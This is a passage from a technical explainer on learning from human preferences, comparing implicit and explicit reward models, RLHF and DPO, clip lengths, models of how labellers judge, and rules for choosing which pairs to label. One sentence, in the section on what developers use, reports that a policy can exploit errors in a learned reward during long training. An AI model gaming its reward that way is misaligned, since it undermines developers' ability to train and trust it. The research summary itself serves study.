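Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, question whether this explains why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately. They used a task involving Hamiltonian cycles, in which checking an answer is far easier than producing one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

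Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on pairs of valid and invalid routes, starting from a Pythia model with a billion parameters. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%. When the researchers used the implicit reward model as a policy, it produced no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

This is possible because an implicit reward measures how far an answer's probability has moved from its probability under the reference policy, and an answer can have a high reward while its probability stays tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that correct answers can outscore all wrong ones by a margin δ even if their total probability grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the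 trained policy may find one only once in 45,000, although its implicit rewards rank every correct answer above every wrong one.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the accuracy gap to the implicit reward's greater dependence on wording. An explicit reward model calculates its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that the network produces for the whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on a label for one response also moves the scores of its paraphrases in the right direction. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so making one wording more likely can make another less likely even if it means the same thing.

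Razin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model learns nothing about tokens missing from its training data. Each label changes only the output weights of the two tokens it compares, so accuracy on any pair of unseen tokens stays at 50%. In a small experiment with longer responses, they trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of those replies, explicit reward models were always right and implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the preference for the new wordings.

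They then trained six language models of one to eight billion parameters on more realistic data. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Same kind of chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
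| Mathematics | Same kind of mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the wording changed, but implicit ones matched or beat them when the subject changed. RLHF mostly involves changes of wording, because the prompts stay much the same while the policy's phrasing drifts. There is less reason to prefer an explicit reward model when reusing one trained on chat for mathematics, although neither kind did well on mathematics.

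### When a network cannot represent the truth

The tie between RLHF and DPO also depends on both networks being able to represent what they are supposed to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when one or both cannot, assuming unlimited labels and perfect training. They judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

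| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

RLHF's separate reward model can lead to a better policy when only the policy network is too limited to represent the optimal policy. RLHF then finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may find a worse one. If instead only the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, RLHF trains the policy towards a wrong target, and DPO can still reach the optimal policy.

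One of their examples shows why. Two responses are equally good, a third is much worse, and the reference policy chooses each a third of the time. The policy network can make one good response more likely only by making the other less likely, and the bad response's probability always falls between theirs. DPO fits the policy to the preferences, which imply equal probabilities for the two good responses, so it leaves the policy at one third each. RLHF optimises for reward, so it can do better by making one of the good responses less likely. A policy that chooses the good responses 86.7% and 1.6% of the time chooses the bad one only 11.7% of the time. Online DPO also stays at one third each, even with a sampling method designed for it.

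When both networks are too limited, the result depends on which one comes closer to the true reward. If the two can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO tie again, but online DPO can beat both. In another example with three responses, offline DPO chose the best one less than 67% of the time, while online DPO reached 87%. However, the labels on new pairs in this example reflected true preferences, which gave online DPO new information that it did not have in the summarisation experiments.

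Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when they limited the policy by freezing half its layers. DPO did better when they limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. When they limited both, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

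Shi and colleagues also use their theory to explain earlier comparisons. Two studies from 2024, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, found that RLHF beat DPO when the reward signal was perfect or good. Rafailov and colleagues had found in 2023 that DPO beat RLHF, but their reward model was built on the small GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data. These results fit the theory, although Shi and colleagues matched them to it afterwards, and the studies differed in many other ways. The starting policy alone can change the outcome. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a Qwen model trained with DPO won 82.0% of decided comparisons against the original chat model when training began from a version fine-tuned for the task, but 46.9% when training began from the chat model itself.

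For language models, the policy network seems more likely to be too limited than the reward model, because the policy has to capture the value of every partial text as well as the final reward. InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. A small reward model could still be too limited if the preferences are complicated.

### How many labels each method needs

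Shi and colleagues also compared the methods when labels are limited but both networks can represent the truth. In their task, a policy writes two tokens. The network describes each token with d features, and only k of them affect the reward of the first token. They measured error as the average squared mistake in the predicted reward difference between the two responses in each labelled pair. With n labels, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k ln d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n.

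The reward model can exploit the fact that few features matter. DPO can't, because its choice of first token must also reflect how well the second token is likely to turn out, and that depends on all the features. Take d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignore constant factors:

DPO: 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1

Reward model: 10 × ln 1,000 / 10,000 = 10 × 6.9 / 10,000 ≈ 0.007

On these figures, the reward model's error of 0.007 is about a fourteenth of DPO's 0.1. But reaching 0.007 requires finding the best set of 10 features out of 1,000, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. For a method that a computer can run efficiently, Shi and colleagues guarantee only the square root of that error, or 0.083, which is barely better than DPO's.

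The proof of DPO's minimum error also applies only when n is at least about d², which here means a million labels. At that point DPO's minimum error is 0.001, while the efficient method's error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.008. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage for reward models only when they are fitted with the impractical method, though the efficient method may do better than its guarantee.

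The reward model's advantage also shrinks as more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, k would be 42 to 75, which raises the reward model's figure to between 0.03 and 0.05 and cuts its advantage to a factor of two or three.

Razin and colleagues criticise the construction for using unusual reward models and a fitting method tailored to one particular reward. In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) build on the theory but also describe its strongest results as stylised. A small experiment by Shi and colleagues provides better evidence for ordinary networks. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 labels about which responses were better or safer. When labels were scarce, explicit reward models predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards.

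### Which explanations are compatible?

The proof that the two methods perform equally well applies only when both find the same best fit. Real training on limited data can lead two similar networks to different solutions, so the proof is consistent with the gap seen in experiments. Simpler rewards, reliance on wording, or both could explain why the solutions differ.

Swamy and colleagues and Razin and colleagues disagree about why explicit reward models rank responses more accurately. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that rewards are simpler to learn than policies, while Razin and colleagues attribute it to implicit reward models being more sensitive to wording. Razin and colleagues have the stronger case, because they varied the wording directly and accuracy changed as they predicted. In their Hamiltonian experiment, checking a response was also much easier than generating one,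 yet the implicit reward model lost no accuracy. Every response in that experiment was a reordering of the same points, so there were few new wordings that could have reduced accuracy.

Ranking accuracy is not the same as the quality of the final policy, however. The model that ranked routes almost perfectly could not write one, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may still explain why RLHF trains better policies than DPO. The two tests by Swamy and colleagues support that view but do not settle it, because reliance on wording could also explain why neither test found a gap. ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so a scorer would lose little by relying on it, and two-word summaries leave less room for paraphrase. A more decisive test would compare the policies that RLHF and DPO produce when responses are long and hard to write but offer little choice of wording.

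The evidence is weakest for the idea that new responses alone help when an old reward model labels them. New labels from people do add information.

### What developers use

Developers often combine the two approaches. Razin and colleagues list published systems that use reward models to guide reinforcement learning, label pairs for DPO-style training, select the best of several responses and filter training data. Labelling DPO pairs with a reward model gives part of the benefit seen in the summarisation experiments without full reinforcement learning.

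Checkable rewards have displaced learned ones mainly in mathematics, programming and similar tasks. According to its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek used rewards based on fixed rules for such problems because a policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward during long training. DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness, which fixed rules could not judge. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, also from 2025, on example answers, then with DPO, then by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

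In theory, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward is right and only the policy is limited. A program that checks answers comes close to this case because it makes few errors, and it needs no preference labels. For open-ended writing, the choice depends on how good a reward model the developer can train. A reward model is most likely to be worth the extra work when labels are scarce, responses are long and good answers are easier to recognise than to write. DPO is safer when the only available reward model is weak.

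## How long should the compared clips be, and must they start from the same state?

A query can show two single frames, two short clips or two complete trajectories. Longer clips give the labeller more context and cover more events, but they take longer to judge, and the label doesn't record which moment led to the preference.

The reward model has to learn from many labels which steps in a clip mattered. Because a clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards, a label against the clip pushes down the reward of every step equally. If a robot walks well for 49 steps and stumbles on the last, the label counts against all 50. The model can correct the penalty on the good steps only through other comparisons, in which clips with similar walking are preferred.

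Short clips also produce more answers from the same amount of viewing, which Assmus and colleagues give as one reason to use them. A labeller who watches 1,000 steps can compare one pair of 500-step clips or ten pairs of 50-step clips. But very short clips often contain nothing to judge. In Atari games with rare rewards, both clips in a pair often earned nothing, and Christiano and colleagues' simulated labeller called a tie. They say that comparing clips instead of single frames kept such ties from dominating the data.

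### Tests of clip length

In the robot test where single frames did much worse than clips, Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels generated by a program, so the failure can't be due to people finding still images hard to read. They judged that single frames would have needed far more comparisons to match the results from clips.

Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. When clips were very short, people needed a while to understand the situation, so cutting the length further saved little time. Above a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They aimed for the shortest clips in that range, which were one to two seconds long. Earlier experimenters had asked people to compare whole trajectories. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons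 as those experimenters had, in less than ten times the human time. They published no timings for individual lengths, so their rule is based on their own experience.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three clip lengths on a simulated running robot. The method learns a separate reward model for each of several labellers who want different things. Here, one simulated labeller favoured speed and the other favoured low effort, and each answered 300 queries. With clips of one or 35 steps, the robot learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. With 50-step clips, it kept improving and performed better than with either shorter length. Clip length also made more difference than using a method to choose informative pairs.

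This test favoured long clips because the number of queries was fixed. Three hundred pairs of 50-step clips contain 30,000 steps of behaviour, while 300 pairs of single steps contain 600. The result supports the earlier finding that longer clips give more information per answer, but it doesn't show whether that information is worth the extra viewing time. The extra time may be modest, since in a small trial two human labellers from the research team each judged 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per pair.

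Assmus and colleagues fixed the total number of steps shown instead. In SP3O, evaluators also estimate what the policy will earn after the clip. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here L is the clip length and N is the number of steps shown. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and ν is the largest error in an evaluator's guess about what follows the clip. The first term grows with L because N steps make fewer clips when each clip is longer. The second term shrinks as L grows because the guess is then about later rewards, which are discounted more.

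Suppose γ is 0.99, ν is 10 and δ is 0.05. With a budget of 100,000 steps, the upper bound on the error is 10.6 for single steps, 9.8 for 100-step clips and 12.3 for 400-step clips. With 400,000 steps, the bounds are 10.3, 6.7 and 6.3, so the longest clips go from worst to best. The formula describes a worst case, so these lengths are not a guide to practice, but it suggests that a larger budget favours longer clips.

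An experiment on a similar running robot supported this. Assmus and colleagues tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget. But the simulated evaluators again knew what followed each clip, and the formula ignores the time people need to understand a new scene. Both suggest that the best clips for people would be longer than those that did best in simulation.

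The segments used to train the policy can differ in length from the clips the labeller compared. *PAWS* (2026) trained a network on 500 preferences between 64-step clips, then used it to guide policy updates based on segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. The success rate fell with each reduction in length. In a separate test, policies trained on whole segments followed an expert policy's ranking of behaviour slightly better than policies trained on single steps, with rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.05 respectively (1 would be perfect agreement). Both correlations are low, but they fit the idea that dividing a judgement of a whole clip among its steps introduces errors.

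### What is the labeller judging?

The right length also depends on what people take into account when they compare clips. The usual formula, with σ for the logistic function, assumes that they compare R, the total reward within each clip:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

The regret model, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, assumes that people judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. The regret of a clip is

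regret = sum over the steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

and the chance of preferring A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

A perfect decision adds nothing to the regret, and a mistake adds whatever it is expected to cost. If each action has only one possible outcome, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)]

The two models can make opposite predictions. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car in one clip speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while a car in another clip escapes a crash with only a scrape. Here is the same example with made-up numbers.

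| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible total from the start, V*(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Reward within the clip, R | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total from the end, V*(end) | −5 | 0 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car heading for the wall, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The regret model predicts that 99% will prefer the car that escaped.

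The regret model requires labellers to recognise good play, which Assmus and colleagues doubt people can do in complicated tasks.

Knox and colleagues also showed that if unlimited labels follow the regret model and cover every pair of clips, any reward function that fits them best has the same optimal policies as the true one. This is not guaranteed under the summed-reward model. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A labeller who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average with a prize of 9 and +0.5 with a prize of 11, so the same labels fit two tasks with opposite best actions. A labeller who judges by regret would label the two tasks differently, preferring the safe action when the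 prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11, whether or not the gamble wins.

Inconsistent answers can help the summed-reward model here, because the size of the majority preferring one clip then indicates how large the gap between the clips is. Knox and colleagues tested this on small simulated grids with risky squares, using 3,000 labelled pairs per grid. When a risky square gave a reward of 100 or −1,000 with equal chance, the summed-reward model led to a near-optimal policy on none of the ten grids with error-free labels, but on all ten with noisy labels. When the rewards were 1,000 and −50, it failed on all ten grids even with noisy labels. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy in every case.

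The summed-reward model has two other gaps. First, in tasks whose length can vary, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy without changing any label. Second, labels on one-step clips contain no information about how much the future should count. Many language-model systems treat a whole response as one step, so their labels lack this information too. This does no harm if the task ends with the response, but it could matter in training over several turns of a conversation.

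### What people's answers show

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on human answers about a delivery game. Participants recruited online learned to drive a van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing badly on comprehension questions, and another 35 because they had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers about pairs of three-move clips.

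The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the summed-reward model. Guessing would give 0.69, so neither model came close to predicting every answer. The researchers then fitted a more flexible formula, with separate weights for the reward within the clip, the value of the end state and the value of the starting state. This reduced the loss to 0.55, and the fitted weights were 0.34, 0.32 and −0.18. Under the regret model all three would be equal in size, and under the summed-reward model the last two would be zero. People therefore gave the end state almost as much weight as the reward within the clip, and the starting state about half as much.

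This is good evidence against the pure summed-reward model, though it comes from one small game. The participants knew the exact rewards, and the researchers chose many of the pairs because the two models disagreed on them. They also added a second batch of pairs to help the summed-reward model, because the reward functions it learned from the first batch alone led to policies worse than moving at random.

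A further experiment with simulated labels varied the clip length from 1 to 20 steps. On 30 random delivery tasks, each model learned from labels generated under its own assumption. Longer clips clearly improved learning with the summed-reward model when the labels were error-free, and improved it somewhat when they were noisy. With the regret model, clip length had no significant effect on learning from error-free labels and only a minor effect with noisy ones. The regret model usually did better, but with error-free labels its advantage had disappeared by 20 steps.

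A likely reason is that regret already includes the consequences that follow a clip, through the value of the end state. The summed-reward model counts only consequences that happen before the clip ends, so longer clips may make up for part of what it leaves out. The experiment also kept the number of pairs fixed, so it measured the benefit of longer clips without accounting for the extra time needed to watch them.

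### Sharing a starting state

If people correct only halfway for where a clip begins, comparing clips that start in different states will bias the labels. Suppose two vans both drive perfectly and earn the same reward within their clips, but one starts and finishes in states worth $10 more. The fitted weights give a score difference of 10 × 0.32 − 10 × 0.18 = 1.4, so about 80% of people would prefer the van with the better start. The regret model and the summed-reward model both predict an even split.

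Starting both clips from the same state removes this bias, because the value of the starting state cancels, whatever weight people give it. The comparison then reflects what the agent did, though luck can still affect the outcome if the environment is random. If each action has a single outcome and both clips also run to the end of the task, the regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the disagreement between the models matters much more for robots than for ordinary chat.

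Starting both clips from the same state is difficult because somebody has to put the agent back in that state. Wilson and colleagues assumed in 2012 that they could reset the system to any state and could pick sensible states to start from. Christiano and colleagues otherwise followed this approach closely but dropped both assumptions. In a simulated robot with dozens of moving parts, most random combinations of positions and speeds can never occur, and good behaviour passes through only a small fraction of the rest. They therefore took clips from whatever states the policy visited.

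Christiano and colleagues accepted that different starting states make answers harder to interpret. Their policies still learned well, even though the labellers knew nothing about the algorithm, so different starts can work. Their experiments did not test whether shared starts work better. The earlier work by Wilson and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because it differed in more than its starting states: it used simulated answers and assumed that the reward measured the distance to an unknown target policy.

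If a simulator can save its state, a developer could return to a state the policy has already visited and run the policy twice from there, which avoids impossible starting positions. This is rarely practical with a physical robot, but it is easy with a language model because the state is just the text so far. Assmus and colleagues cite two methods for language models, from 2024 and 2026, that compare segments with a shared starting point.

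### Comparing responses to different prompts

For a language model, the equivalent of a different starting state is a different prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the theory of reward models doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. A reward model scores each response together with its prompt, so a label can compare responses to different prompts. DPO can't use such pairs directly because it needs both responses to share a prompt.

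They argue that mixing prompts should reduce mistakes in the labels. They assume that people choose correctly more often when the gap in reward is larger, with probability σ(β × gap), where β measures the labeller's skill. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good. If their rewards follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and β is 1, labellers choose correctly 67.5% of the time. This rises to 72.5% with a variance of 2 and 77.8% with a variance of 4.

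Mixing prompts has the same effect as increasing the variance, because some prompts tend to get better responses than others. If the average reward also varies between prompts, with a variance of 1, pairs from different prompts behave like pairs with a variance of 2, and accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues proved that mixing prompts never lowers the expected accuracy for a broad class of reward distributions, provided accuracy depends only on the size of the gap.

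That condition is doubtful for people. Deciding whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law seems harder than choosing between two poems, even if the gap in quality is the same. The extra accuracy may also come from information that the policy can't use. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves all same-prompt preferences unchanged. Comparisons between prompts can reveal that constant, but a language model's policy doesn't need it, because the model can't exchange a hard question for an easy one the way a robot can move from a worse state to a better one. In the example above, half of the variation in reward comes from the prompts, so many of the easier comparisons are easy because the prompts differ, which doesn't help the policy choose a response.

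Sun and colleagues also note that estimates of reward differences are most reliable when the two responses are fairly close in reward. When nearly everyone prefers one response, a small error in the estimated percentage who prefer it becomes a large error in the estimated gap. Larger gaps produce more accurate labels, but their size can be harder to learn.

Comparing across prompts looks most useful when responses to the same prompt are so similar that the choice between them is almost random. It could also help a developer who needs scores that are comparable across prompts, for example to filter training data with a single cutoff. Earlier in 2024, Yin and colleagues introduced a related method called RPO, which compares responses to the same and similar questions and weights each pair by how similar the responses are. They train the policy directly and do not examine how best to spend a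 labelling budget.

Neither proposal has replaced the usual practice. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and still trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt.

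## Which pairs of trajectories are worth asking about?

A store of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 possible pairs, and a labeller may have time to judge a few hundred. Labels on many of the pairs would barely improve the reward model, because it already predicts the answer or because the two clips look alike. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people label. Here it estimates how useful a label on each candidate pair would be and selects the most useful pairs. Finding the best set of queries would take too much computation, as Lee, Smith and colleagues note in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences. Every rule in use is therefore an approximation, and some do no better than choosing pairs at random.

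### How the selection rules work

Most selection rules start with a pool of pairs drawn at random from the agent's recorded behaviour. A program scores each pair and sends the highest-scoring ones to the labeller.

- Uniform random choice needs no scores. Every pair has the same chance of selection.
- Ensemble disagreement needs several reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on a different random resample of the labels, and drew ten candidate pairs for every query they would ask. Each model predicted the chance that a labeller would prefer the first clip. The program then asked about the pairs whose three predictions had the highest variance.
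- Entropy measures how close a prediction p is to 50%. Its formula is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which gives 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. One reward model is enough.
- Coverage ignores the predictions and spreads the queries out. The program repeatedly adds the candidate furthest from all the pairs it has already chosen, which keeps it from asking nearly the same question twice.
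- Mutual information estimates how many bits the answer would reveal about the reward function.
- D-optimal design, which comes from the statistics of planning experiments, looks for pairs that together narrow down the weights in the reward function as much as possible.

Lee and colleagues also tested hybrid rules, which shortlist uncertain pairs and then pick a well-spread subset of them.

The table below shows how entropy, disagreement and mutual information score four pairs when there are three reward models.

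| Predictions of the three models | Entropy of the average | Disagreement (variance) | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 bits | 0.027 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.3, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.51 bits | 0.017 | 0.12 bits |

Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, as do three predictions of 0.5, so entropy gives both pairs the same score. In the first case the models disagree, and the answer will favour some over others. When all three predict 0.5, the pair may be a tie, and the answer can't help to choose between the models. Disagreement correctly gives such a tie a score of zero, but it also gives zero to a pair on which all three models predict 0.5 because they have learned too little, for instance because neither clip resembles anything in the training data.

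The formula for mutual information is

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

For predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this is 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.35 bits. H(average prediction) measures how unsure the program is about the answer. The subtracted average is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the right reward function, because people's choices are noisy.

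Mutual information and disagreement can rank pairs differently. If three models predict 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for one pair and 0.3, 0.02 and 0.02 for another, disagreement is higher for the first pair. Mutual information is higher for the second, because two of the models predict an almost certain answer there, and the opposite answer would be strong evidence against both.

D-optimal design requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot's speed and energy use. For text, the features can be the numbers in a language model's internal representation. Each answered query adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information matrix, where x is the vector of differences between the two behaviours' features and p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first behaviour. As the determinant of this matrix grows, the range of weights that fit the labels shrinks, so the program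 asks about the pair that would raise the determinant most.

Suppose nine past pairs differed by one unit of speed and one pair differed by one unit of energy use, and all the predictions were equally uncertain. The determinant is proportional to 9 × 1 = 9. Another speed pair would raise the product to 10 × 1 = 10 and another energy pair would raise it to 9 × 2 = 18, so the program selects the energy pair.

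### Tests on simulated robots and games

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models with choosing them at random, using 700 simulated labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent worse, so it saved no labels there. Scoring the pairs took little compute, since 700 queries required predictions for only about 7,000 candidate pairs, but the method also had to train three reward models, while random choice needs only one. They called their rule a "crude approximation" and suggested that an ideal rule would estimate the value of the information in each answer. The results are averages over only five runs per robot task and three per game, so small differences between the rules could be due to chance.

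Lee and colleagues found a clearer benefit on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. Over ten runs per rule, disagreement and entropy both led to higher returns than random choice. Coverage slowed selection and brought no improvement, probably because a wide spread of queries includes many about behaviour that has little to do with walking. They compared the rules at equal numbers of queries, so the results show how much better the robot walked, not how many labels were saved. They also concluded that the effects of such design choices vary with the task, so results from one robot may not generalise.

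The gain was smaller on the simulated running robot that Adikari and colleagues used. With 300 queries per simulated labeller and ten candidates for each query, choosing by entropy was consistently ahead of random choice over five runs, but only slightly. They kept random choice as their default because it needs no uncertainty estimates or extra passes through the reward model.

### Better estimates of uncertainty

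These mixed results might mean only that a few networks poorly capture what the labels leave uncertain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, a five-step method that can generate any number of plausible reward models without training each one.

1. Train one small network on eight labelled pairs and record how its weights change along the way.
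2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most.
3. Describe the plausible reward models by a bell-shaped distribution over positions along these 200 directions, which is far easier to handle than a distribution over every weight in the network.
4. Draw 100 reward models from this distribution, use them to calculate the mutual information of the candidate pairs, and ask about the best pair.
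5. Update the distribution with the new label using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity as measurements arrive, and return to step 4.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries per run from a pool of 150,000 pairs. They also tested four other ways of representing uncertainty. For each one, they measured how well the reward model predicted held-out simulated labels throughout the run, and compared queries chosen by mutual information with random ones.

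| How the method represents uncertainty | Average gain over random queries | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

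Choosing queries by mutual information helped the ensemble most, improving its results by 0.12 over random queries. PreferenceEKF's gain was too small to rule out chance, but it learned faster overall, and its results were 0.05 better than the ensemble's when both used chosen queries. These figures imply that with random queries, PreferenceEKF's results would have been about 0.16 better than the ensemble's, a larger improvement than the ensemble got from choosing its queries. When queries were chosen by disagreement or entropy instead, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling did better than with random queries.

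Choosing queries by mutual information rather than at random added little to PreferenceEKF's running time, which averaged 12.1 minutes instead of 9.9, or about two extra seconds per query. The ensemble took roughly five times as long as PreferenceEKF. Last-layer sampling took 780 minutes with chosen queries and 571 with random ones, so choosing 60 queries added three and a half hours of computing. A person working at the 2017 pace could label 60 queries in five minutes, so the extra computing makes sense only if the labels come from scarce experts.

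Better predictions also did not lead to better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models from all five methods, the policies performed about equally well, and close to the level of policies trained on the true reward. Even the weaker reward models were apparently good enough for these tasks.

### Pairs whose order is already clear

Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) that D-optimal design can waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear from the estimates. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 for one pair, give or take 2, and 0.2 for another, give or take 0.8. The first gap is between 1 and 5, so the first response in that pair is almost certainly better. The second gap is between −0.6 and 1.0, so either response could be better. Choosing pairs only by margin of error would select the first pair, because its margin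 is larger.

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule instead asks about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the pair with the clear order and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the doubtful one. A negative value means the order is settled.

They proved that the saving can be large in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small reward gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that always asks about the pair with the widest margin of error needs a number of answers that grows as d/ε², because it keeps returning to every pair until the hardest one is settled. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 answers and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

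The saving on real data is harder to judge. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, converted the texts to features with a two-billion-parameter language model, and trained only a final linear layer on the labels. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 queries, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, because this version doesn't use the answers. Asking about the pairs closest to 50%, which is the entropy rule for a single model, was slow at first but nearly caught up later.

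Zhao and Jun also had the trained reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and used two larger reward models to judge the picks. The greedy rule beat every alternative, but its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the differences could be due to chance. All these comparisons used equal numbers of labels, so they don't directly show how many labels the greedy rule would save.

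The method needed little computation because the language model stayed fixed. The model processed each text only once, and choosing a batch then took simple calculations on the stored features. A developer who retrains the whole reward model would have to recalculate the features after every update, and the margins of error would be less reliable.

Zhao and Jun found a weakness of the entropy rule in a test on 100 artificial pairs. In 40 of these pairs, the reward gap was small and the two trajectories differed in much the same way from pair to pair. The entropy rule selected those 40 for its queries, which gave little information about the other 60, so it settled the order of far fewer pairs than the other rules did.

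Zhao and Jun aimed to order every pair correctly, which is stricter than a policy needs. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 answers are about one pair with a gap of 0.1. Getting that pair wrong would lower the policy's reward by at most 0.1. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

### Pairs that people cannot judge

A reward model's prediction for a pair is often uncertain because the two clips are about equally good, which makes people unsure too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks the better clip 88% of the time when the reward gap is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. If each clip was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, one answer gives 0.47 bits of information about which is better when the gap is 2, and 0.007 bits when it is 0.2. More than 60 people would have to judge the close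 pair to provide as much information as one person judging the clear pair.

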